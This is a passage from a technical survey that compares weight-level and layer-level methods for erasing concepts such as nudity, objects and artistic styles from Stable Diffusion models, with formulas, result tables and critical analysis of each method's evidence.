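A large weight with a highly active input scores low if other inputs determine the output. Deng and colleagues then calculate the average score with the concept, $\mu_c$, and the average and standard deviation without it, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$. A weight's response to the concept is $\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$, where subtracting $\sigma_b$ adds the margin that ConceptPrune lacks. They rank weights by the average strength of this response and by the share of denoising steps at which it is among the strongest. A weight that responds strongly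 at only one step therefore ranks below one that responds throughout.

ConceptPrune handles several targets by merging their lists of weights. Deng and colleagues found that this severely degrades images, because some weights respond to nearly every concept and probably contribute to image generation in general. Their method counts how many targets each weight responds to and keeps the weight if the count reaches a set fraction of the total. In their tests, it zeroed less than 0.3% of the weights.

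This rule assumes that the targets are unrelated. If an editor wants to remove ten dog breeds, a weight that responds to all ten may be the one that produces dogs, but the rule would keep it. With a single target, the rule zeroes nothing, because every selected weight responds to 100% of the targets.

### CAD: estimating what each weight contributes

A highly active weight may work against the concept, or its effect may disappear in later layers, so high activity doesn't prove that the weight helps to produce the concept. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask how the output would change if the weight were missing. Their method is CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model), and its erasing version is CAD-Erase.

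CAD needs a number $J$ that expresses how strongly the model responds to the concept. For erasing, Nguyen and colleagues use the gap between the noise predictions with and without the target prompt $c$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

They hold the first prediction constant while calculating how $J$ depends on the weights. When $J$ is zero, the prompt makes no difference.

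The theory starts from a linear model. Let $m_i$ be 1 if weight $i$ stays in the network and 0 if an editor knocks it out by setting it to zero. CAD assumes that

$$J \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

so each weight adds a fixed amount $\alpha_i$ to $J$, whatever happens to the others. Shah, Ilyas and Madry had found that such a model works well for image classifiers and language models. They fitted it by knocking out random parts of a network many times and recording the results, which took 100,000 trials to explain one decision of an image classifier and 200,000 for a language model. Their components were also far fewer than 860 million. An ordinary regression needs at least as many trials as it has coefficients, and diffusion makes each trial slower because generation takes many steps.

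CAD replaces the trials with calculus. The gradient $\partial J/\partial w_i$ gives the rate at which $J$ changes as weight $w_i$ changes. Setting the weight to zero moves it by $-w_i$, so if the rate stayed constant along the way, zeroing a set of weights $S$ would lower $J$ by

$$J(w) - J(w_{S\to 0}) \approx \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each term in the sum is one weight's score, which estimates $\alpha_i$. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to score all the weights. On the researchers' hardware, editing out an object took 66 seconds with CAD and 230 seconds with ConceptPrune.

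Three weights are enough to show how the score works:

| Weight | Gradient | Score | Predicted effect of zeroing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $J$ falls by 0.2 |
| −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | $J$ rises by 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | $J$ falls by 0.3 |

The smallest weight matters most because $J$ is very sensitive to it. Zeroing the first and third weights should lower $J$ by about 0.5. An editor who judged the weights by size alone would start by zeroing the weight of −2, which would strengthen the concept.

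### How good is the approximation?

To test the scores, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed a small random set of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the actual change in $J$ with the predicted one. Over 1,000 repetitions, the two correlated well.

The test is fair for random sets, but the edit removes the weights with the highest scores, which may interact more. Suppose $J$ is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Each has a gradient of 1 and a score of 1, so CAD predicts that zeroing both will lower $J$ by 2. In fact $J$ falls from 1 to 0, and zeroing either weight would have been enough. If a concept depends on chains of weights like this, CAD will delete many weights unnecessarily. A stronger test would compare predicted and actual changes for the weights CAD selects.

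The researchers' scaling experiment is another reason for caution. Under the linear model, multiplying the weights that work against a concept by 1.5 should have changed $J$ half as much as doubling them, yet only doubling removed the target. Classification accuracy doesn't have to follow $J$ closely, but such a sudden drop in accuracy suggests that small scores don't simply add up to a visible result.

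### How much CAD removes

CAD-Erase removes at most a fixed share of the weights in each row of each linear layer, rather than the highest-scoring weights in the whole network. The share is 0.1% for objects and 0.075% for nudity. In the widest feed-forward layers, a row of the second matrix has 5,120 weights, so a 0.1% cap allows about five to be removed. The cap prevents the edit from wiping out one output while leaving the rest alone.

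Like ConceptPrune, CAD works best in the feed-forward layers. Averaged over the ten ImageNette classes, zeroing weights there left 1.8% accuracy on the target class and 71% on the other classes. In cross-attention layers the figures were 25% and 42%, so CAD removed less of the target and did more damage to the other classes. UCE does succeed in cross-attention layers, but it gives the weights new values instead of deleting them.

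Nguyen and colleagues present these results as support for their localisation hypothesis, which holds that a small number of weights carry a concept and that removing them stops the model from producing it without affecting anything else. The results for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit the first part. The second part is too strong, because average accuracy on the other classes fell from 78% to 71%, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the deleted weights serve several concepts. When they varied the share of weights removed, though, accuracy on the other classes fell most after accuracy on the target was already close to zero.

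"Localised" here means that the weights are few, though they can be far apart. Causal tracing had suggested that many layers carry a concept, and CAD's result is compatible with this because its cap on deletions per row spreads them across the layers. As with LocoGen's layers, a successful edit doesn't show that the selected weights stored the concept.

The method also works less well on some other models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on churches fell only from 91% to 38%, although most other objects nearly disappeared. Nudity detections on the I2P prompts fell by 64% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 95% in version 1.4. For version 3.5, Nguyen and colleagues deleted at most 0.03% of the weights, and they don't report whether deleting more would have reduced detections further.

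### Weights that suppress a concept

A negative score means that $J$ should rise when the weight goes. Nguyen and colleagues used this to strengthen concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws badly, with a version of the method called CAD-Amplify. It needs a different $J$, because a larger gap between two predictions doesn't guarantee a better picture. They took five photographs of each object and defined $J$ as the negative of the usual training error on them:

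$$J = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore improve the model's noise predictions for those photographs. Accuracy rose from 7.2% to 27.6% on "cassette player", from 69% to 98% on "chain saw", and to more than 93% on three other classes. It fell by up to four percentage points on the remaining classes.

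The researchers conclude that some weights suppress concepts, and they were the first to report this in diffusion models. The word "suppress" may overstate what they showed. Choosing deletions that reduce the error on five photographs is a crude kind of fine-tuning, and it could make generated cassette players look more typical even if the deleted weights had not been suppressing them. The evaluation is also slightly circular, because the researchers picked photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly and then used ResNet50 to grade the results. The scaling experiment is better evidence for suppression, since doubling weights with negative scores made the target disappear.

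The same technique can be misused. Removing 0.1% of the weights with negative scores for "naked" raised nudity detections on I2P prompts from 798 to 991. Anyone who has downloaded a model can make such a change in about a minute.

### Training the mask

CAD calculates its scores once, in the intact network, so it can't take account of how one deletion changes the value of the next. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, train the choice of weights instead. They leave the original weights $\theta_0$ fixed and multiply each one by a mask value $M_i$ between 0 and 1:

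$$\min_m\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta_0\odot M), \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10 m_i}}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ can be the training objective of almost any erasure method. The researchers call the result P-ESD when they use the objective from ESD.

A choice between keeping and deleting has no gradient, so ordinary training can't optimise it directly. The smooth function solves this by letting each mask value fall gradually from 1 towards 0. Every $m_i$ starts at 1, so $M_i$ is almost exactly 1 and the model is practically unchanged at first. After 250 training steps, the researchers zero every weight whose mask value is 0.5 or less and fully restore the others. This makes the final network differ from the one they trained, but the factor of 10 keeps the difference small by pushing most mask values close to 0 or 1.

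The method has a close mathematical relationship with CAD. With all mask values at 1, the gradient of the objective with respect to $M_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_i} = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

which is CAD's score with a different objective. CAD deletes weights on the basis of this first gradient. P-ESD recalculates it after every step, so once one of two redundant weights is nearly gone, the pressure to remove the other can disappear. This may be one reason why P-ESD needs so few deletions. For nudity it removed 0.0012% of the weights, which is about 10,000 if the percentage refers to the U-Net, or a hundredth as many as ConceptPrune deletes for an object. Detections on I2P prompts fell from 817 to 19, compared with 122 after ordinary ESD.

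Yang and colleagues still decide in advance where training may delete weights. To erase nudity or objects, they allow deletions everywhere except the cross-attention layers, and to erase styles, only in those layers. When they erased a style, most of the deletions were in the value matrices, which fits the evidence that values determine what the image receives from a word.

### Why weights and not whole neurons?

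Yang and colleagues first looked for neurons rather than single weights. They compared activations in the original model with those in a model edited by ESD, and picked out the channels that had changed most. They decided against deleting these neurons, even though adversarial prompts could switch them back on, because a neuron may take part in many concepts, for instance by responding to a colour or a material. Deleting one weight cuts a single connection and leaves the neuron available for other uses.

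They tested this by zeroing the most affected neuron in each layer of a model that ESD had already edited. This model avoided nudity for 87% of the test prompts, compared with 95% for P-ESD, and its ordinary images were worse, with an FID of 17.31 against 13.60. Both results favour deleting individual weights over whole neurons, but the methods also differed in other ways. The neurons came from convolutional blocks, the researchers chose them by their change in activation instead of by training, and ESD had already edited the rest of the network. A trained mask over whole neurons in the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

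Another way to limit the damage is to switch neurons off for only part of the generation process. NeurErase, a method by Li, Liu and colleagues, switches off neurons in the cross-attention value matrices only during the early denoising steps, so they can contribute to other concepts later. But this requires a change to the program that runs the model, and a user who has the original weights can leave that change out.

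## What if the selected weights are retrained instead of switched off?

A weight set to zero no longer contributes to any image. Retraining can instead look for a value at which the weight no longer helps draw the target concept but still helps draw others. It can also work when switching weights off fails. When Mansi and colleagues switched off the units they had selected for "dog", the model kept drawing dogs.

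Masked fine-tuning combines the selection of weights with ordinary training. The editor computes a gradient for every weight to see how strongly it affects the target, keeps the weights whose gradients exceed a threshold, and freezes the rest. Each training step then has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, M\odot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training minimises, and $M$ is the saliency mask, which is 1 for a weight that may change and 0 for a frozen one. The gradient that sets the mask can come from a different loss than $\mathcal{L}$, and the mask can stay the same throughout training or change along the way.

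### SalUn: one mask for all of training

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used a mask fixed at the start. They take images of the target, calculate the usual training error on them in the original network, and select the weights with the largest gradients:

$$M_i = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2\right| \ge \gamma$$

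They set $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the weights may change. In a U-Net with 860 million weights, that would be 430 million, while CAD deletes at most 0.1% of each row. The formula also includes no comparison with other concepts. A weight that affects every image passes as easily as one that affects only the target, so the protection of other concepts depends entirely on the training loss:

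$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{keep}})\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the network treat the target like a different concept $c'$. The second is the ordinary training error on images of concepts to keep, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

On the ten ImageNette classes, ResNet50 no longer recognised the target in 99.8% of SalUn's images, compared with 99.4% of ESD's. SalUn also had a slightly better FID on the other classes, at 1.22 against 1.49. The 99.4% for ESD is much higher than the 87% that follows from Gandikota and colleagues' tests, so the two groups probably used different settings.

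The evidence that the mask itself helps comes mostly from smaller models. Fan and colleagues tried to remove the influence of a tenth of the training images from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They compared each edited classifier with one trained from scratch without those images. Adding the mask to the same training method narrowed the average gap between the two from 7.15 points to 1.15. For a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, they show pictures instead of measurements. With a random mask, the edited model produced noise for "airplane" and poorer images of some other classes.

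The size of the mask also affected the results in this diffusion model. When 90% of the weights could change, airplanes disappeared but image quality fell. When only 10% could change, the model still drew airplanes. The best size is therefore a compromise between removing the concept and preserving image quality, and the median isn't a natural boundary between relevant and irrelevant weights.

SalUn did much worse on nudity. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, tested it on 931 sexual prompts from I2P. NudeNet found no exposed breasts or genitals in the images, but the CLIP score was only 18.8. Their own method left five detections and scored 30.7. They describe many of SalUn's pictures as meaningless images of people. This may be because of the images used to preserve the model's other abilities. For nudity, Fan and colleagues used 800 images, all of "a photo of a person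 wearing clothes", so the loss did not penalize the network for getting worse at landscapes, animals or even varied pictures of people.

### TRuST: a mask based on the CLIP score

TRuST, a method by Mansi and colleagues, changes both the signal used to choose the mask and the training loss. It selects weights only from the query, key and value matrices in cross-attention layers. The model generates an image from the target prompt, CLIP scores how well the image matches the prompt, and the gradient of that score shows how much each weight influences the match. Mansi and colleagues argue that this ties the mask to the concept, whereas SalUn's noise error has no direct connection to what appears in the picture.

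A weight enters the mask if the size of its gradient exceeds

$$\gamma = \mu_G + \xi\,\sigma_G$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient sizes, and $\xi$ is normally 2. Suppose ten weights have gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 55. SalUn's median rule selects the last five. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation about 15, so TRuST's threshold is about 40 and only the last weight passes.

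After every training step, TRuST generates new images and recalculates the mask. The training itself uses one of two losses. The Concept Influence Penalty (CIP) counts the selected weights and tries to reduce their number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIP}} = \beta\sum_i M_i + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR) makes the noise prediction for the target less sensitive to the weights:

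$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}} = \beta\,\log\left|\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{target}})}{\partial\theta}\right| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The logarithm is used because these gradients are around $10^{-11}$, too small to train on directly. Reducing a gradient requires computing the gradient of that gradient, which takes a lot of memory. CSR needed 50 GB on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while CIP needed 13.6 GB.

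$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, the preservation loss, is the ordinary training error on 350 captioned images covering 80 COCO concepts.

The formula for CIP counts how many weights exceed a threshold. A slight change to a weight almost never changes this count, so the count has no useful gradient. If the formula were implemented literally, only the preservation loss would train the weights. P-ESD had to solve the same problem with a smooth mask. The CIP software presumably uses a smooth substitute, but the published formula has none.

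The count also doesn't directly measure a concept's influence, because the threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of the gradients. If training halved every gradient, the threshold would halve too, and the same weights would still pass. A lower count therefore means that fewer weights stand out from the rest, but the concept doesn't necessarily have less influence overall.

### What TRuST preserves, and how quickly it works

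Mansi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after erasing nudity. The image scores below come from ordinary COCO prompts, and the steps and hours from a separate comparison of training costs:

| Method | Change in FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Training steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 31.3 | 0.813 | – | – |
| ESD | 1.47 | 30.7 | 0.805 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
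| SalUn | 27.31 | 26.2 | 0.735 | 1,300 | 2 |
| TRuST with CIP | 0.016 | 30.95 | 0.808 | 100 | 0.72 |
| TRuST with CSR | 0.030 | 30.43 | 0.811 | 60 | 0.25 |

The very large FID gap between TRuST and SalUn can't be attributed to their masks alone. TRuST's preservation loss uses COCO images and the test uses COCO prompts, while SalUn's standard setup for removing nudity preserves only images of clothed people. A fair test of the masks would use the same preservation images for both methods.

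The difference between 0.016 and 0.030 is too small to interpret. In other tests in the same paper, FID changes for models with nudity erased range from 0.002 to 0.095, so results vary from run to run by more than this difference. Images can also change while FID stays the same. By CLIP score, TRuST with CSR did slightly worse than ESD.

These small changes in FID didn't carry over to other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, FID changed by 4.79 with CIP and 3.24 with CSR. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, it changed by 3.10 with CIP and 1.11 with CSR. Mansi and colleagues describe these results as similar performance with minimal collateral damage. The 4.79 change is larger than the one they report for ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although FID changes on different models aren't strictly comparable.

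TRuST needs 13 to 22 times fewer steps than SalUn, but each step takes longer because it involves generating images and recalculating the mask. Overall, TRuST is about three times as fast as SalUn with CIP and eight times as fast with CSR. UCE, which involves no training, still takes less than a minute.

TRuST also did well at removing styles. On *UnlearnCanvas*, the average of unlearning and retaining accuracy for "Van Gogh" was 98.2% with CIP and 100% with CSR. A harder test used 300 prompts for various objects in Van Gogh's style. After ten steps with CIP, the style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the score for the rest of the prompt fell from 0.933 to 0.817. The second drop came mostly from flowers, trees and other natural subjects, which Van Gogh often painted.

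The paper's results don't consistently support its description of CIP as "hard" unlearning and CSR as "soft". On prompts for nudity, TIFA was 0.46 after CIP and 0.31 after CSR, so CSR removed more of what the prompts described.

The evidence that TRuST removes combinations such as "boy holding a gun" is partly circular, because it relies mainly on the CLIP score, which was also used to choose the weights. Editing the model to remove one combination lowered the score on its prompts from 31.3 to 19.3. CLIP scores on retained prompts use the same network, though the edit doesn't directly try to raise them. FID, TIFA and the vision-language model used to judge unlearning and retaining accuracy were not used to select the weights.

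### How many weights does TRuST change?

The researchers tested three thresholds with CIP:

| $\xi$ | Units selected | Average of unlearning and retaining accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 93.4% | 70 |
| 2 | 15 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 300 |

Selecting fewer units made training slower, but going from 34 units to 15 improved accuracy. The average accuracy doesn't show whether selecting 34 left more of the target intact or damaged more of the rest. Accuracy reached 100% with 15 units, so the test can't show whether selecting seven would be more precise. The researchers chose $\xi=2$ to balance accuracy and speed.

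These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a "concept neuron" as a single weight. The key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain about 19 million weights. In most distributions, a few per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, which here would be hundreds of thousands of weights instead of 15. A few extreme outliers could produce such a low count, but then changing 15 weights would have to be enough to remove a concept from the whole network. Even if the mask selected 15 new weights at each of 110 steps, training would change at most 1,650 weights.

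The counts would make more sense if each unit were an attention head. Mansi and colleagues plot gradients averaged over heads, and their switch-off test zeroes the selected neurons' "activations", which single weights don't have. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 128 cross-attention heads, and the key or value weights of one head number between about 31,000 and 123,000. Fifteen such units would contain between half a million and two million weights. If this reading is right, TRuST is closer to editing parts of layers than single weights, and its results provide little evidence about the smallest edits.

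### Does the mask need to move?

Mansi and colleagues argue that a fixed mask goes out of date because training changes which weights matter. In their plots, the number of selected weights in SalUn changes after every step. With TRuST, the number falls sharply under CIP and gradually under CSR.

If the number of selected weights changes, some weights must have crossed the threshold, but the count doesn't measure how many were replaced. It could fall by half while the remaining weights were all in the original mask, or stay constant while every selected weight was replaced. SalUn's median rule would always select half of the weights if the median were updated too, so its count can change only if the threshold stays fixed. Counting the weights shared by the first and fiftieth masks would be more informative.

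Comparing fixed and moving masks directly is a better test of whether movement matters. Mansi and colleagues built SalUn++, which keeps SalUn's noise-based signal but recalculates the mask after every step. SalUn++ needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and damaged other concepts less, but training took six hours instead of two. TRuST, which also has a moving mask, needed only 60 to 100 steps.

Moving the mask therefore accounts for a small part of the saving in steps. The researchers attribute the rest to the CLIP signal, but TRuST also uses different losses, a stricter threshold and different images to keep. Isolating the CLIP signal's effect would require adding it to SalUn++ and changing nothing else. Freezing TRuST's first mask would show how much moving the mask contributes to TRuST itself.

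*Sculpting Memory* provides a cleaner test of movement, and it appeared before TRuST. Li and colleagues add up the gradients during a warm-up phase to choose the first mask. Every few steps, they then drop some of the selected weights and replace them with frozen weights that have the highest accumulated gradients. The size of the mask stays the same, but the share they replace shrinks over time:

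$$\tau(t) = \frac{r}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $r$ is the initial share and $T$ the total number of steps. The share is $r$ at the start, half of that midway and zero at the end, so the mask settles down before training finishes. The training loss moves each target towards a broader class, such as from "tench" to "fish".

When all ten ImageNette classes were erased, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 8.4% of images with a moving mask and 17.5% with a fixed mask. When three classes were erased, the figures were 9.3% and 19.4%. The moving mask thus cut the recognition rate by about half, at least when several concepts were erased at once. Li and colleagues don't report how the fixed mask affected other concepts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the moving mask preserves them better.

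The same paper suggests that the choice of layers can matter more than the size of the mask. The researchers changed the share of frozen weights in different parts of the U-Net and measured accuracy on the erased classes, where lower is better, and the CLIP score:

| Where weights could change | 20% frozen | 50% frozen | 80% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 24.3% / 27.9 | 20.9% / 27.0 | 21.4% / 27.3 |
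| All cross-attention matrices | 21.5% / 27.1 | 8.4% / 26.4 | 11.0% / 27.0 |
| The whole U-Net | 2.0% / 19.8 | 0.1% / 19.9 | 0.1% / 19.7 |

Training throughout the U-Net removed nearly everything, but the CLIP score fell to about 20 whether the mask froze a fifth or four fifths of the weights. ESD-u scored 22.5 in the same setting, and its images were meaningless noise. Freezing most of the weights evidently didn't prevent the damage, but training only cross-attention avoided it at all three mask sizes.

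### PECKER: masking only half of the training

*PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mask like SalUn's to Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD). SFD trains the model on its own generated images, with a second network providing the training signal, so it doesn't need the original training data. SFD redirects the target concept to another concept while preserving the others.

PECKER recalculates its mask during training, but applies it only when the model is being trained to forget the target. When the model is trained on the concepts to keep, every weight can change. This may help repair damage anywhere in the network, but it also means the finished edit isn't confined to the selected weights, so calling PECKER a sparse edit would be misleading.

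PECKER is essentially SFD with a mask, so comparing the two measures the mask's effect fairly directly. Ma and colleagues removed one class from small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images. On CIFAR-10, the mask raised the share of successful removals from 93.7% to 98.8% and barely changed FID (5.81 instead of 5.71). On STL-10, removal rose from 99.2% to 99.5% and FID improved from 20.84 to 19.49. SFD's removal rate fluctuated considerably late in training on CIFAR-10, so the size of the gap there depends on when training stopped.

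The results for Stable Diffusion are mixed. On I2P prompts, detectors flagged 3.2% of PECKER's images as inappropriate, compared with 11.0% of SFD's. PECKER also trained on 100,000 generated images instead of 300,000. After PECKER erased Brad Pitt, a face detector recognised him in 0.4% of the images with faces, compared with 2.5% for SFD. PECKER did worse than SFD on Angelina Jolie, at 2.9% compared with 1.1%.

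PECKER also produced more images in which the detector found no face (18.9% for Pitt and 15.1% for Jolie) than SFD (less than 2%) or the unedited model (10% to 12%). The replacement concepts were "a middle-aged man" and "a middle-aged woman", so a successful edit should still produce a face. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that PECKER achieves some of its forgetting by removing facial features.

### Removing concepts one after another

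A company that receives removal requests over several months would have to edit the same model repeatedly. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) simulated this by removing 12 styles or 12 objects from the *UnlearnCanvas* model, one at a time. After each removal, they tested whether the model could still draw 12 other styles and 8 other objects.

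The first experiments used Concept Ablation, which retrains the model to treat the target concept like an anchor concept. The first removal worked well. After 12 successive removals, the model still avoided the targets but could no longer draw anything meaningful. Starting again from the original model and removing all the targets together preserved much more of the model's abilities, but each new request meant repeating the earlier removals.

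The method from *Sculpting Memory* held up better than Concept Ablation, but its images also collapsed by the twelfth request. A changing mask alone therefore doesn't prevent the collapse, and it may contribute to it, because it lets training alter more weights in total than a fixed mask of the same size.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift, the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. Drift grew with each request when they removed concepts in sequence, but stayed nearly constant when they removed them together. After six concepts, the sequential model had drifted much further even though both approaches had used 2,100 training steps, so extra training wasn't the cause.

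A standard approximation explains why drift could be harmful. If $L$ is the training error on retained concepts, then for small changes

$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert+\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $H$ describes how quickly the gradient changes around the original weights. Staying close to $\theta_0$ limits the damage. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so a large drift in a harmless direction could leave the retained concepts intact.

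One remedy they tested was selective fine-tuning. Before each removal, they calculated CAD's score for every weight, using the erasure loss and ignoring the score's sign. They then retrained only a fixed percentage of weights with the highest scores, instead of deleting them as CAD does. Selective fine-tuning reduced drift and preserved more of the other concepts. It helped most with concepts of a different kind from those removed, such as objects when styles were removed, but other styles remained harder to protect.

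Gradient projection worked better for those closely related concepts. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and the method removes the parts of each update that would change how the key and value matrices process their text vectors. This resembles SPEED's null-space constraint, applied during training. Selective fine-tuning limits how much the weights change, and projection also controls the direction of the change. Combining the two improved the results further, and Lee and colleagues recommend this as a starting point.

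Selective fine-tuning also helped when ESD was used to remove celebrities from SDXL. In this case, however, removing each celebrity from a separate copy of the original model and then merging the copies preserved more than either selective fine-tuning or projection alone.

They also found that the weight changes were highly correlated when they replaced different targets with the same anchor. They conclude that training mainly relearns the anchor in the target's place. If so, a mask based only on the target may select weights that respond to the target but miss some that are needed to generate the anchor.

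## Which does better when layers and weights are compared directly?

The paper that introduced CAD has the most direct comparison. Nguyen and colleagues removed the same ten ImageNette objects from the same models with CAD, which zeroes selected weights, and with UCE, which rewrites whole key and value matrices. They also ran ESD, ConceptPrune and RECE. RECE starts from a model that UCE has edited, searches for text vectors that still bring the target back, and redirects those as well. The paper lists accuracy class by class, and averaging over the ten targets gives these percentages:

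| Method | SD 1.4: target | SD 1.4: other classes | SD 2.1: target | SD 2.1: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| ESD | 0.7 | 51.2 | – | – |
| UCE | 3.3 | 78.9 | 2.5 | 73.0 |
| RECE | 0.1 | 77.8 | 0.7 | 67.9 |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3 | 66.0 | – | – |
| CAD | 1.8 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 78.9 |

In the published table, two entries for other classes under the unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 repeat UCE's scores and contradict the model's accuracy on each class. The 81.0% here is corrected for these errors.

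In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CAD removed slightly more of the target object than UCE but did more damage to the other classes. In version 2.1, UCE removed more of the target and did more damage. The difference in damage held for all ten target objects in both versions.

The averages for removal are less reliable because one or two objects dominate them. Nearly all of UCE's 3.3% in version 1.4 comes from churches and garbage trucks, each of which the classifier still recognised in about 15% of images. On the other eight objects, UCE averaged 0.2% and CAD 1.6%. Churches also dominate the averages in version 2.1, where the classifier still recognised them in 23% of images with UCE and 38% with CAD. UCE therefore removed a typical object more completely in both models, while CAD did better on a few hard objects in version 1.4.

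The ranking flips between two versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is weak evidence about layers and weights in general. The two versions have different text encoders, and UCE works directly on the encoder's vectors, so its side effects could easily change between them. CAD may also have made a weaker edit in version 2.1, where it removed less and did less damage. Testing each method at several strengths would show which explanation is right, but the paper has only one setting per method for version 2.1.

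Two methods of the same kind can also differ more than UCE and CAD do. ESD and UCE both edit whole layers, but in version 1.4 their accuracies on other classes are 28 points apart, compared with 8 points for UCE and CAD.

### Nudity, styles and larger models

For nudity, Nguyen and colleagues counted NudeNet's detections on the 4,702 I2P prompts. The smaller counts below include only buttocks, female breasts and genitals, and leave out armpits, bellies, feet and male chests:

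| Method | SD 1.4: all | SD 1.4: smaller count | SD 2.1: all | SD 2.1: smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 798 | 344 | 761 | 292 |
| UCE | 229 | 85 | 304 | 103 |
| RECE | 98 | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| ConceptPrune | 62 | 23 | – | – |
| CAD | 43 | 28 | 277 | 105 |

CAD clearly outperforms UCE in version 1.4 but not in version 2.1. RECE does far better than both in version 2.1, although it edits the same matrices as UCE. This came with a drop in its CLIP score on COCO from 31.6 to 29.3, while UCE and CAD stayed above 31.3. How strongly a method edits the model evidently matters more here than whether it changes matrices or single weights.

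UCE does slightly better on artistic styles. On average across five artists, UCE changed the target artist's pictures by an LPIPS of 0.198 and the other artists' pictures by 0.075, while CAD changed them by 0.245 and 0.112. But UCE's list of concepts to protect included the other four artists in the test, and CAD has no such list. Protecting them also made UCE slower. It needed 386 seconds for an artist and 9 for an object, while CAD needed 66 for either.

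Nguyen and colleagues also tried CAD on two larger models, this time without comparing it to UCE. Nudity detections fell from 748 to 95 in SDXL and from 514 to 157 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 result is weaker than it looks because detections of genitals rose from 13 to 16 and the CLIP score fell from 32.1 to 30.6, although CAD had barely changed the score in the older models.

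### The same operation in different layers

CAD's developers repeated the object test in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with deletions confined to one kind of layer at a time:

| Where CAD zeroed weights | Target accuracy | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention layers | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention layers | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

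A plain residual connection has no weights, so the last row presumably refers to the U-Net's convolutional residual blocks.

The feed-forward results match CAD's results in the main comparison for every class, so that comparison was between zeroed weights in feed-forward layers and rewritten matrices in cross-attention layers. The edits therefore differed in layer type and operation as well as in the size of the unit edited.

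In cross-attention layers, CAD did far worse than UCE, which had scored 3.3% and 78.9%. Changing fewer weights was clearly no guarantee of precision.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let $W_0$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the target $(1, 1)$ and an unrelated concept $(1, -1)$. An edit that changes all four weights can remove the target and leave the other concept exactly as it was:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

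Zeroing only the top-left weight of $W_0$ turns the target into $(0, 1)$ and the other concept into $(0, -1)$, so each loses one of its two components. Zeroing the remaining diagonal weight as well would remove the target completely, but it would also remove every other concept. A change to the whole matrix can follow the direction of the target's text vector, whereas deleting a weight affects every prompt that uses the same input component.

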